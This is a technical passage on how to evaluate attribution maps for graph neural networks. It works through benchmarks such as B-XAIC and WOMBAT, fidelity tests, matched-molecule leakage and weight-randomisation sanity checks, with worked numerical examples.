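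*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared attribution methods on molecules whose labels followed simple rules, such as "contains a benzene ring" or "contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group". For rules with two groups, the dataset had equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only one or neither, so that neither group could serve as a proxy for the other. The atoms in the groups named by the rule counted as the correct explanation. The comparison included only the best tenth of the trained networks, all of which had an accuracy above 95 per cent.

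The methods included gradient × input, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and, for GAT, attention weights. The attention scores were averages over layers and heads, with each edge's weight split equally between its two nodes, so they did not account for the messages or the target. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) did best across tasks and model designs. CAM multiplies an atom's final embedding by the weights of the output layer. It therefore maps each atom's activation along the direction the output layer uses, without tracing anything back to the inputs.

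These scores measure faithfulness only if an accurate network uses the rule that generated its labels. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) reported that their networks detected benzene and three-membered rings with an AUROC of at least 0.989, and took this as a sign that the networks had identified the meaningful parts of the molecule. But high accuracy shows only that the network's rule gives the right answers on the test molecules.

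*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) criticised comparisons with planted motifs. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the problems. Several patterns may each be enough to predict the label, and the network may have learned only one of them. A network that predicts poorly may use a different rule. Some planted motifs are also so easy to find that a random choice of nodes or edges recovers them.

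A house-shaped motif shows the first problem. If no other part of the graph contains a triangle, a network can recognise the house by its triangular roof alone. A faithful map would then highlight only three of the five nodes, and the benchmark would give it a lower score for omitting the other two. GATT's high scores on house-shaped motifs also depend on the assumption that the network learned to use the whole house.

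Agarwal and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid these problems and included it in a software library, GraphXAI. When a graph has several valid explanations, GraphXAI compares a map with each and keeps the best match. None of the eight methods they tested did well on every measure. In a test that keeps only the highest-scoring parts of the input, explanations were much less faithful for networks trained to find houses than for those trained to find triangles. Careful design makes shortcuts less likely, but the networks still learn from data, so researchers can only assume that they learned the intended rule.

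Generated graphs may also be too easy. *Addressing the Scarcity of Benchmarks for Graph XAI* (2025) argues that they lead researchers to overestimate what explanation methods can do, and that realistic datasets are so few that comparisons depend heavily on chance.

### Decorrelated channels

If the network is uncertain, a better attribution score can come from a change in the network instead of a better method. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, changed how the networks from the 2020 benchmark were trained. One penalty decorrelated the hidden channels of the last layer. Another made the output layer's weights sparse, so that each prediction depended on fewer channels. They trained 80 networks for each combination and measured the AUROC of the maps:

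| Task, method and network | No penalty | Decorrelation | Sparse output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, Grad-CAM, GCN | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.718 | 0.715 |
| Benzene, Grad-CAM, GAT | 0.670 | 0.659 | 0.697 | 0.716 |
| Benzene, CAM, GCN | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Benzene, CAM, GAT | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Amine, ether and benzene, CAM, GAT | 0.691 | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.699 |

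Decorrelation alone raised some scores slightly and lowered others slightly. Most of the gain for Grad-CAM came from the sparse output layer. Henderson and colleagues expected cleaner channels to give cleaner maps, which is consistent with the problems that superposition causes for single neurons. But both penalties also change what the network learns, and the scores would also rise if the network relied more on the benzene ring.

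Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had similarly noticed that attribution accuracy fell in later training epochs, even when the networks did not overfit. Either the maps got worse or the networks switched to a different rule that worked equally well. AUROC against the planted motif would fall in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### B-XAIC

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, still used trained networks but checked more carefully what they had learned. Their benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, ranging from detecting a boron atom to counting rings. GIN was the most accurate design, with F1 scores, weighted by class size, above 92 per cent.

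To check whether the networks followed the intended rule, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the atoms of each motif with carbon and ran the networks again. The F1 score for boron fell from 99.8 per cent to 0, and for indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen, from 99.3 to 8.6. For a group of 480 patterns that interfere with laboratory assays, it fell only from 94.0 to 39.6, so those networks still had other evidence to use. The indole result is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the ring system's nine atoms are already carbon and the replacement changes only the nitrogen. It doesn't show how much the network uses the other atoms. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee that a network relies only on the intended motif.

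They also tested molecules without the motif, where they argue that no atom should stand out. A map passed if none of its scores was an outlier, meaning more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the middle half of the scores. The averages for GIN over the seven tasks were:

| Method | AUROC for motif atoms | Share of motif-free molecules with no outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
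| Gradient × input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |

SubgraphX, which searches for an influential subgraph, was worse than the gradient methods at finding motifs but much better on molecules that had none. Proszewska and colleagues interpret the gradient methods' outliers as a failure to represent the absence of a motif. But for saliency, an outlier can be correct. A network that detects boron may respond more strongly to a change at one carbon atom than at another, and saliency should show that difference. We can tell whether an outlier is an error only if we also know the network's rule for motif-free molecules.

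### Label propagation with fixed weights

*A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) uses classifiers with hard-coded logic to label nodes in synthetic graphs, so the rule each model follows is known. An explanation has to match that rule, whatever patterns the data contain.

*A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) extended the idea to edges with a network that gives each node the majority label of its neighbours. A node of class 1 starts with the vector (1, 0), a node of class 2 with (0, 1) and an unlabelled node with (0, 0). Each layer adds up the neighbours' vectors, subtracts the other class's total from each entry and applies a ReLU. If a node has three neighbours of class 1 and one of class 2, the sum is (3, 1), the subtraction gives (2, −2), and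 the ReLU leaves (2, 0). The network rescales this to (1, 0) before the next layer, so that a large majority counts no more than a small one.

Nerini and colleagues count an edge as important if it belongs to a minimal set whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability to one half or less. They prove which edges meet this definition in a two-layer network, so the correct answer no longer depends on what a network happened to learn. The target is still an output at one node.

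Several methods rated an edge as important even though the next edge on its route to the target was unimportant. Nerini and colleagues corrected this with a rule that if the edge from B to A is unimportant, all the edges leading into B are also unimportant to A. On the Arxiv citation graph, they measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which falls quickly when irrelevant edges rank high. The rule raised this area from 92.1 to 96.9 per cent for integrated gradients, from 97.5 to 99.2 for LRP, and from 65.7 to 96.2 for deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation.

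The size of the weights also caused errors. Multiplying them all by the same positive factor leaves the network's rule correct and every classification unchanged, but in dense graphs it changed how well deconvolution and LRP separated important edges from the others. Smaller weights helped because many scores had been too close to zero to rank reliably. Part of these methods' poor performance therefore came from the arbitrary scale of the weights.

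### WOMBAT's gated networks

WOMBAT, the benchmark that Matuszek and colleagues built, brings hand-set weights to real molecules. It consists of 14 networks, each of which detects one chemical motif. The largest has seven message-passing layers. Every atom's input marks its element and its number of attached hydrogens, and every bond's input marks its type. The message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is a product of three gates:

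$$m_{u \to v} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{from}}^{\top} x_u) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{to}}^{\top} x_v) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{e}}^{\top} e_{uv})$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. If the sender, the receiver or the bond has the wrong type, its gate is zero and so is the message. The receiving atom sums its messages, adds a constant $b$ and applies a ReLU. A negative $b$ lets the network count neighbours. For example, if $b = -3$ and each nonzero message is 1, a neuron is active only if at least four neighbours send one.

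The network for aldehydes needs only one layer. One neuron is active at a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. Another is active at a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a single bond to some other atom. The motif is present if both are active at the same carbon.

Matuszek and colleagues built two readouts that turn the final embeddings into a prediction. Let $p_v$ be the product of all the final entries at atom $v$, which is positive only if every required neuron is active there. The readouts amount to

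$$r_1 = \max_v\, p_v, \qquad r_2 = 1 - \prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_v)$$

The readout $r_1$ takes the largest product and can exceed 1. The readout $r_2$ equals 1 whenever any $p_v$ is at least 1.

To validate the networks, Matuszek and colleagues ran each one on more than five million molecules from the PubChem database that lacked its motif, including hard cases that shared at least half of the motif's structural fingerprint. They also ran up to five million molecules with the motif, although the rarest motif occurred in only 24. With a threshold of 0.5, no network made a mistake. When a map highlights the wrong atoms, the network is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although they acknowledge that these tests are not a formal proof.

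### Two readouts, opposite rankings

Matuszek and colleagues then tested the attribution methods on up to 10,000 molecules that contained each motif, or as few as 100 for the slowest methods. They scored an atom by adding the absolute values of its entries' scores. The mean AUROC over the 14 motifs was:

| Method | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
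| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The main weakness of the gradient methods with $r_1$ is that the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy of a repeated motif. The mean AUROC was lowest, at 0.870, for a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, probably because many molecules contain several such carbons.

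With $r_2$, saliency and gradient × input give every atom a score of zero. In a molecule with the motif, at least one atom has $p_v \geq 1$, so its factor in $r_2$ is zero and its ReLU has zero slope. The zero factor also multiplies the gradients of all the other atoms. The networks classify molecules identically with either readout, so a benchmark that used only one readout could rank saliency near the top or at chance, depending on which it used.

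Integrated gradients avoid this because they start from zero inputs, where $r_2$ has not yet reached its limit. In acetaldehyde (CH₃–CH=O), scaling all atom and bond inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies each of the two messages by $\alpha^3$. Their product at the middle carbon is $\alpha^6$, which is also the value of $r_2$. The middle carbon appears in both messages, so it gets 2/6 of the credit. The oxygen, the other carbon and the two bonds get 1/6 each. Every atom receives a score, but an atom map would omit the third of the prediction that goes to bonds.

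Under $r_2$, integrated gradients ranked all motif atoms above all other atoms in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For the other three, the method did so in more than 99, 94 and 85 per cent of the molecules.

PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score each edge from the final embeddings of the two atoms it connects, averaged 0.536 with both readouts. In the larger networks, most motif atoms have a final embedding of zero because earlier layers have passed their information to the atom where the network finishes detecting the motif. Scores based only on final embeddings can't identify these atoms, which contributed only in earlier layers. CAM was not in the comparison, but it also scores atoms by their final embeddings and would have the same problem.

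### Credit for a carbon outside the motif

Because every weight in WOMBAT has a known purpose, Matuszek and colleagues could trace the remaining errors of integrated gradients neuron by neuron. In one case, involving a six-layer network and a molecule with a ring of six carbon atoms, a ring carbon outside the motif scored higher than the motif's NH₂ group.

The error begins in the first layer, where one neuron is active at CH₂ carbons with at least two carbon neighbours. The ring carbon is next to such a CH₂ group and helps activate the neuron there. This added activation passes to a neighbouring CH carbon in the second layer and stays there through the fourth. In the fifth layer it reaches the atom where the network completes the motif, and in the sixth it raises the final activation at that atom.

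Matuszek and colleagues varied the ring carbon's input from zero to its full value and kept all the other inputs at their full values. The prediction from $r_2$ never changed, because the rest of the molecule was enough to keep $r_2$ at its limit. $r_1$, which has no limit, did increase.

Integrated gradients, however, scales all the inputs together. When the other inputs are at about 98 per cent of their values, $r_2$ has not reached its limit, so increasing the ring carbon's input raises the prediction. The method adds the positive gradient from this short stretch of the path to the ring carbon's score.

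A smaller example reproduces the effect. Let $x_m$ stand for the motif and $x_o$ for an atom outside it. The model computes an internal activation $z = x_m + x_m x_o$ and outputs $\min(z, 1)$. When $x_m$ is 0, $z$ and the output are both 0. When $x_m$ is 1, the output is 1 whether or not the outside atom is present. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $z = \alpha + \alpha^2$, which reaches 1 at $\alpha \approx 0.62$. The output's gradient with respect to $x_o$ is $\alpha$ until that point and 0 afterwards, so the outside atom's score for the output is $0.62^2/2 \approx 0.19$.

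| Target | Value with both | Value without the outside atom | Score of the motif | Score of the outside atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activation $z$ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Output $\min(z, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Whether the outside atom counts as a contributor depends on what the map explains. A map of $z$ should highlight the atom because it raises $z$ from 1 to 2. A map of the output should leave it blank because the output is the same with or without it for every combination of whole atoms. Similarly, highlighting the ring carbon is an error in a map of WOMBAT's prediction, but the ring carbon does contribute to the final neuron's activation, $f_k(v)$, at the atom where the network completes the motif. A benchmark that accepts only motif atoms would mark a correct feature map as wrong.

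Matuszek and colleagues scored only the predictions, but their networks' weights also define every internal neuron, so the same networks could be used to test feature attribution directly. The correct atoms for each neuron would have to come from that neuron's own definition, and would include neighbours that raise its activation beyond what the motif requires.

Another motif gave integrated gradients more trouble, with errors in 173 of 1,137 molecules. It includes a nitrogen atom with two ethyl groups, and the network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and for those with four. The neuron for four neighbours computes

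$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

when all inputs are scaled by $\alpha$, so it stays off until $\alpha$ is about 0.91. In one molecule, a CH₃ carbon outside the motif was the nitrogen's fourth neighbour. Its gradient on the prediction was zero for most of the path and rose sharply from about 0.96.

The network classifies this molecule correctly with or without the extra carbon, because one of two circuits detects the motif in each case. When the carbon's input is partway between zero and its full value, the nitrogen activates neither circuit and the prediction falls to 0. No real molecule can produce this input, but it still contributes to the attribution.

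### The same predictions with a blurred map

For aldehydes, integrated gradients were perfect on all 9,999 test molecules. Matuszek and colleagues then rewrote the aldehyde network to make integrated gradients fail, using six layers instead of one. The first layer adds a neuron that is active at every atom with at least one neighbour, so it carries almost no information. The next four layers only pass on the aldehyde signals, and each signal gets through only if a neighbouring atom has the extra neuron active. The sixth layer combines the signals.

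Every atom in a molecule of two or more atoms has a neighbour, so the extra condition always holds and the predictions under $r_2$ stay the same. But along the path from zero inputs, each signal's strength now depends on the surrounding atoms, so those atoms also receive gradients. With this version, integrated gradients were perfect on only 7.6 per cent of the molecules. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, so an average can be high even when almost every map contains a mistake.

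Two networks have identical integrated gradients if they give the same output at every point on and around the path. These two give the same output for whole atoms but different outputs at points in between. The blurred map misrepresents which atoms decide the prediction, but it reflects real connections inside the new network. A neuron in that network's fifth layer depends on surrounding atoms in a way that no neuron in the one-layer version does, even though both networks follow the same aldehyde rule.

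### Ordinary layers, rings and attention

The high scores of integrated gradients depend partly on WOMBAT's unusual messages. The gates block most irrelevant atoms, and setting an atom's input to zero has the same effect as removing it. Matuszek and colleagues also set the weights of a network with GINEConv, a more common type of layer that adds atom and bond inputs before a ReLU. This network detects molecules that contain both a carbonyl group and a fluorine atom bonded to another atom, and it made no mistakes on a million molecules.

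Integrated gradients had a mean AUROC of only 0.71 on this network, and none of their 9,999 maps was perfect. Saliency averaged 0.79, with three perfect maps. The network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, the same as a missing input, so integrated gradients can't give the carbonyl oxygen any credit. They also miss the atom next to the fluorine. That atom must be present to receive the fluorine's message, but its own input adds nothing to the prediction, so an attribution to node inputs can't show that it matters.

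Results from this network also cast doubt on the outlier test for molecules without the motif. Integrated gradients passed that test every time in the 14 gated networks, but only 15 per cent of the time in this one. Many molecules in the test contain fluorine or a carbonyl group but not both, and whichever is present raises the network's output, though not enough to change the class. A faithful map should highlight it and can therefore fail the test. Some of the failures in B-XAIC could have the same cause, but with trained networks nobody can tell how many.

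Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. WOMBAT shows that an error can occur and why, but not how often trained networks cause it. B-XAIC is closer to ordinary practice and measures how often maps disagree with the intended rule, but it cannot establish for certain what caused each disagreement. Because the two benchmarks measure different things, an error that appears in both deserves the most attention.

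Standard message passing can't reliably detect particular cycles, so WOMBAT's motifs contain no rings, although its test molecules may. This excludes benzene and indole, two of the most common targets in benchmarks that use trained networks. WOMBAT's networks also have no attention layers, which Nerini and colleagues leave to future work. Tests with hand-set weights have found specific errors in gradient methods, but the evidence for attention maps still comes from trained networks whose rules researchers had to assume.

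## Tests that change the input or the model

For most trained networks, nobody knows the rule that an attribution map should show, but researchers can still check the map by changing the graph and running the network again. If the map is right, removing its highest-scoring nodes should change the target, here a latent, more than removing other nodes does. The steering experiments on GraphCast instead changed a latent and measured the effect on the forecast.

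### Removing nodes and keeping nodes

Let $S$ be the set of top-scored nodes, $G \setminus S$ the graph without them, and $G_S$ the graph with nothing else. If $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, the two standard measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = p(G) - p(G_S)$$

A good explanation has a large $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$, because the prediction gets worse without the top nodes, and a small $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$, because those nodes alone are enough to preserve it. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) defines both with accuracy instead of probability, so a removal counts only if it makes a correct prediction wrong or a wrong prediction correct.

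For a feature, the activation takes the place of the probability:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_k = f_k(v; G) - f_k(v; G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}_k = f_k(v; G) - f_k(v; G_{S \cup \{v\}})$$

Node $v$ has to stay in the graph because the feature has no value at $v$ without it, but one can test $v$'s own input by replacing it. Dividing both measures by $f_k(v; G)$ makes strong and weak features comparable, provided the activation isn't close to zero. Nodes with negative scores need a separate test, because removing them should raise the activation.

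In the a–b–c chain, c contributes 1.0 of the feature's value of 2.25 at a, but keeping only a and c lowers the feature to 0 because c's contribution reaches a only through b. A node can therefore score highly even if keeping it on its own preserves none of the feature.

### What else a removal changes

Deleting a node also changes how many neighbours other nodes have. In the chain, deleting c when its input is 0 raises the feature at a from 1.25 to 1.5, even though c contributes nothing.

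Attention has a similar effect, because deleting a neighbour makes the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again. This is why deleting p raised the feature in the earlier example with neighbours p, q and r, even though p's message was empty. Setting a node's input to zero doesn't change the number of neighbours, but it can still change the attention weights, and zero may stand for a real value such as average temperature. Lowering an edge's attention score, as in the tests of GATT, changes only the attention. The evidence that a node matters is stronger when both deleting it and replacing its input change the feature.

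The altered graph may also be unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on whole molecules can respond unpredictably to half a molecule, so a large drop in its output may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the missing atoms. Zheng and colleagues report that ordinary fidelity measures sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

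One response, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains a new model on inputs without their top-scored parts. Such inputs then match the new model's training data, but the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the class. ROAR also needs a new model for every attribution method. It doesn't help test attributions of an internal feature, because the new model may not have that feature.

### Robust fidelity

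Robust fidelity keeps the original model and removes less. It deletes a random fraction $\alpha^{+}$ of the top-scored nodes, or a random fraction $\alpha^{-}$ of the others, and averages over many draws. Zheng and colleagues describe it for class predictions. For a feature, the first measure becomes

$$\mathrm{RFid}^{+}_k = f_k(v; G) - \mathbb{E}\left[f_k\left(v; G \setminus S'\right)\right]$$

where $S'$ is a random subset of $S$ that contains a share $\alpha^{+}$ of its nodes. Setting $\alpha^{+}$ to 1 gives the ordinary test. The second measure removes a random share of the nodes outside $S$ in the same way.

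If a graph has 40 nodes, 10 of them in the explanation, and both fractions are 0.5, one half of the test removes 5 of the explanation's nodes and the other half removes 15 of the remaining 30. Fifteen missing nodes may still be too many, and some models are unreliable after even a small change. F-Fidelity addresses both problems. It limits each removal to a share $\beta$ of the whole input, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the test removes at most 4 nodes from either group. It also fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to the same limit. Because these random removals don't depend on any explanation, they can't favour one attribution method over another.

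To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation method, which gave them a series of methods whose correct order they knew. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures. The tests covered images, time series and text, where removing one element doesn't change how many neighbours the others have.

Fine-tuning can move or rotate a model's features, so the direction $w_k$ may not mean the same thing in the fine-tuned copy, although the class labels still do. Before using such a copy, one would have to check that $f_k(v)$ still has nearly the same values on intact graphs. Random partial removal doesn't need this check because it doesn't change the network.

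### Redundant nodes

Removing one node at a time fails when several nodes carry the same information, as with the feature that needs only one of two marked neighbours. Both neighbours look irrelevant, but keeping either one alone preserves the whole activation, which shows that each is sufficient.

Testing every pair of nodes would catch simple cases of redundancy, but GraphCast's mesh has about 839 million pairs, and testing them could still miss redundancy in a storm, where hundreds of nodes may hold similar information. Removing whole groups of nodes is more practical. The groups can be chosen from the attribution map, such as the top 1, 5 and 10 per cent of nodes, or from knowledge of the subject, such as all the atoms of a nitro group or all the mesh nodes within 500 kilometres of a storm's eye.

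### Do the maps beat random choices?

Removing almost anything can lower the target, so a drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, compared nine ways of explaining a prediction on nine datasets. One of the methods chose edges at random, and another chose node attributes at random. The test kept the top 25 per cent of edges or attributes and measured how far the prediction moved, averaged over a node and slightly altered copies of it. Random edges had the lowest value of this error on most of the datasets.

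That result partly reflects what each method removes. An edge explanation leaves the node's own attributes intact, while an attribute explanation deletes most of them. Since the gradient explanations score attributes, random attributes are the fairer control:

| Error after keeping the top 25% | Loan defaults | Arxiv citations |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| Random attributes | 0.098 | 0.529 |
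| Gradient | 0.092 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.528 |

Even against this control, the gradient methods were no better than chance on the citation graph, and integrated gradients were clearly worse on the loan data.

A larger benchmark from May 2026 gave gradients a better result. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested eight graph models on eight datasets in which the task is to classify nodes. They explained all eight models with the same gradient saliency, so the benchmark compares models, not attribution methods. An edge's score was the sum of the gradient norms at its two ends:

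$$s_{(u,w)} = \left\|\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_u}\right\| + \left\|\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_w}\right\|$$

Here $Y$ is the score of the predicted class. For each test node, they masked the top 10 per cent of edges within two hops, then masked all the others instead, and combined the two results:

$$\mathrm{char} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}^{+}\,(1 - \mathrm{Fid}^{-})}{\mathrm{Fid}^{+} + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}^{-})}$$

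If masking the top edges lowers the probability by 0.5 and masking the rest lowers it by 0.1, the combined score is 0.64. The benchmark reports how far this score exceeds the score of randomly chosen edges, multiplied by 100. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on molecules, deleting the top 20 per cent of atoms:

| Model | Edges, average of eight datasets | Atoms, toxicity (Tox21) | Atoms, activity against HIV |
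|---|---|---|---|
| GFT | 31.3 | 45.4 | 16.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 27.2 | 57.0 | 2.4 |
| GIT | 24.3 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| GCN | 14.0 | 59.9 | 2.6 |
| BGRL | 12.9 | 37.4 | 33.9 |
| GraphMAE | 11.2 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| GAT | 9.9 | 48.5 | 9.7 |
| UniGraph2 | 9.6 | 30.9 | 2.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that saliency consistently beats random edges for only a small subset of the models. Their results are somewhat more favorable than that, since the average advantage was positive in all 64 combinations of model and dataset, but some advantages were smaller than the variation between training runs. For GAT on a graph of Amazon products, for example, the average advantage was 2.0 with a standard deviation of 4.0. Only GFT, GraphSAGE and GIT showed large and reliable advantages, and even those varied by dataset. GFT's best result came on a graph of Wikipedia articles, where masking the top edges lowered the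 class probability by 58.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for random edges.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad map. On Tolokers, a graph of crowdsourcing workers, GAT's advantage was only 0.2. Masking either the top edges or all the others barely changed the model's confidence. The model hardly used the edges, so no ranking of them could have scored well.

The random edges are also a weak baseline. They came from anywhere within two hops, while edges next to the target node tend to have both larger gradients and larger effects, so saliency could beat them just by scoring closer edges higher. A stricter control would draw random edges at the same distances as the top-scored ones. In the atom results, the models that did best on HIV activity were among the weaker ones on toxicity, so a method that works for one target may not work for another, even in the same kind of network. None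 of these tests used an internal feature as the target.

### Molecules that differ in one fragment

Chemists often compare two molecules that are identical except for one fragment. Because both molecules are real, such pairs can test attribution maps without giving the network graphs with parts deleted. *MolLedger* uses these pairs to evaluate maps for eleven properties that affect how the body handles a drug, including solubility and how fast the liver breaks the drug down.

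The swapped fragment has at most 12 atoms, and the rest of the molecule is the core. The atom that joins them counts as part of the fragment because one of its neighbours changes. The test compares MolLedger's built-in atom scores with several methods applied to an ordinary graph network of similar accuracy. It uses two main measures. The exactness gap is the difference between the prediction and the sum of the atom scores:

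$$\text{gap} = \left|\hat{y} - \sum_i s_i\right|$$

For integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, the paper first subtracts the prediction for the baseline from $\hat{y}$. Leakage is the share of the change in scores that falls on the core:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{core}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{core}}| + |\Delta_{\text{fragment}}|}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference in that part's summed atom scores between the two molecules. If the core's total rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and the fragment's from 0.5 to 1.3, leakage is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20 per cent. Because the formula sums the atom scores first, it misses opposite changes that cancel within the core. If one core atom gained 1 and another lost 1, leakage would be zero.

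| Method | Exactness gap, range over 11 properties | Leakage, range over 11 properties | Leakage, logD | Leakage, permeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolLedger | 0 | 0.16–0.48 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08–0.57 | 0.16–0.46 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75–2.28 | 0.42–0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Attention | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

LogD describes how readily a drug dissolves in fat compared with water, and permeability describes how easily it crosses a layer of intestinal cells. Of these methods, Grad-CAM had the worst leakage and the largest exactness gap. It leaks because it weights each channel by the average gradient over all atoms, so a new fragment also changes the weights applied to the core. The core atoms' activations also change through message passing. The exactness gap is large because Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a single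 point and a baseline of all-zero activations, which is unlikely to have occurred in training.

Integrated gradients, with 256 points along the path, came much closer and leaked less than MolLedger on five of the eleven properties, but they still explained the measured differences between molecules badly. For solubility in water, the change in the fragment's scores differed from the measured change by 4.01 on average, compared with 1.00 for Grad-CAM and 0.56 for MolLedger. This is probably because the two molecules usually have different baseline predictions, since setting all inputs to zero leaves each molecule's bonds in place. Neither leakage nor the exactness gap includes the difference between baselines.

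MolLedger's gap of zero follows from its design and doesn't identify the atoms that matter. The paper proves that such a network can make the same predictions while splitting the total among the atoms in any positive proportions. To choose among these splits, MolLedger trains its scores to follow known chemical quantities, such as each atom's contribution to fat solubility. This makes the scores more plausible, and they agreed better with related chemical properties that the training left out. For permeability, the AUROC for agreement with hydrogen-bond donors was 0.94 with this training and 0.66 without it. This agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the training rewarded something very similar.

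### Attention to atoms that didn't change

*MolLedger* also includes LigandFormer, a network whose atom scores are the average attention each atom receives over all layers and heads. The exactness gap is undefined for these scores because they sum to one in each layer, not to the prediction. This fixed total also means that leakage is not meaningful, since core atoms must receive less attention when a new fragment receives more, even if their role has not changed.

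Suppose three core atoms and a one-atom fragment each have an attention weight of 0.25. Replacing the fragment with one whose weight before normalisation is three times as large gives the new fragment 0.5 and each core atom 1/6. The core's total attention drops from 0.75 to 0.5, although the core is unchanged. A chemist comparing the two attention maps might conclude that the core had become less important. To compare the core atoms with one another, one can divide each atom's weight by the core's total, which gives 1/3 in both molecules. To explain a feature, one would compare the weighted messages instead.

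### When leakage is correct

Some leakage can be justified even when only the fragment differs, because a fragment can change what the core does. *MolLedger* gives an example in which one molecule has a methylimidazole group and the other a pyrimidine. A nitrogen in the methylimidazole attaches the molecule to a protein that pumps drugs out of cells, which allows a second site in the core to bind too. The core therefore matters more in that molecule, and some leakage is justified, but the maps showed little difference in the core between the two molecules.

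The results for simpler networks support this argument. Without the part that gives each atom information about the whole molecule, MolLedger's leakage for one measure of solubility fell from 0.43 to 0.18, but its average prediction error nearly doubled, from 76.0 to 146.5. A network can have low leakage because it ignores interactions that affect the answer. LogD, which is close to a sum of separate contributions, had the lowest leakage of any property in MolLedger.

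Leakage can reflect a real interaction or a fault in the map. To tell which, researchers can make the same change to a core atom in both molecules and compare the effects on the model's prediction. If the effects differ, the model does treat the core differently in the two molecules, and a faithful map may show it. If the effects are equal for every core atom and every group of core atoms, the leakage is harder to explain as a real interaction.

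With matched pairs, one can also ask why an internal feature $f_k(v)$ differs between the molecules at a node $v$ in the core. If the fragment is outside the feature's receptive field at $v$, then $f_k(v)$ must be identical in both molecules, and so must any correct map of it. Grad-CAM could fail this test in a large molecule, because its channel weights depend on the number of atoms.

### Scrambling the weights

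A randomisation test changes the network instead of the graph. It replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, what it shows did not come from training. It may come from the input, the design of the network or the attribution method.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps even with random upper layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using class information. Maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients often kept the outline of the object, because both methods multiply by the input.

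Later work questioned how much the test can establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results reflect the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, most maps will highlight the object whatever the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Strongly active channels in those layers stay active and probably still affect the output, so even a correct map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps pass the test easily, since a map of random numbers would change completely every time.

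On a graph, a map that stays the same when the weights are scrambled gives no information about what the network learned, but it can still describe the computation correctly. In the a–b–c chain, for example, the layers average over neighbours and multiply by a single learned weight. Replacing that weight with another nonzero number rescales all three gradients equally, so the saliency map keeps its proportions of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Those proportions are exactly right, because the graph alone determines how much each node matters. Under gradient × input, node a scores zero whatever the weights, because its input is zero.

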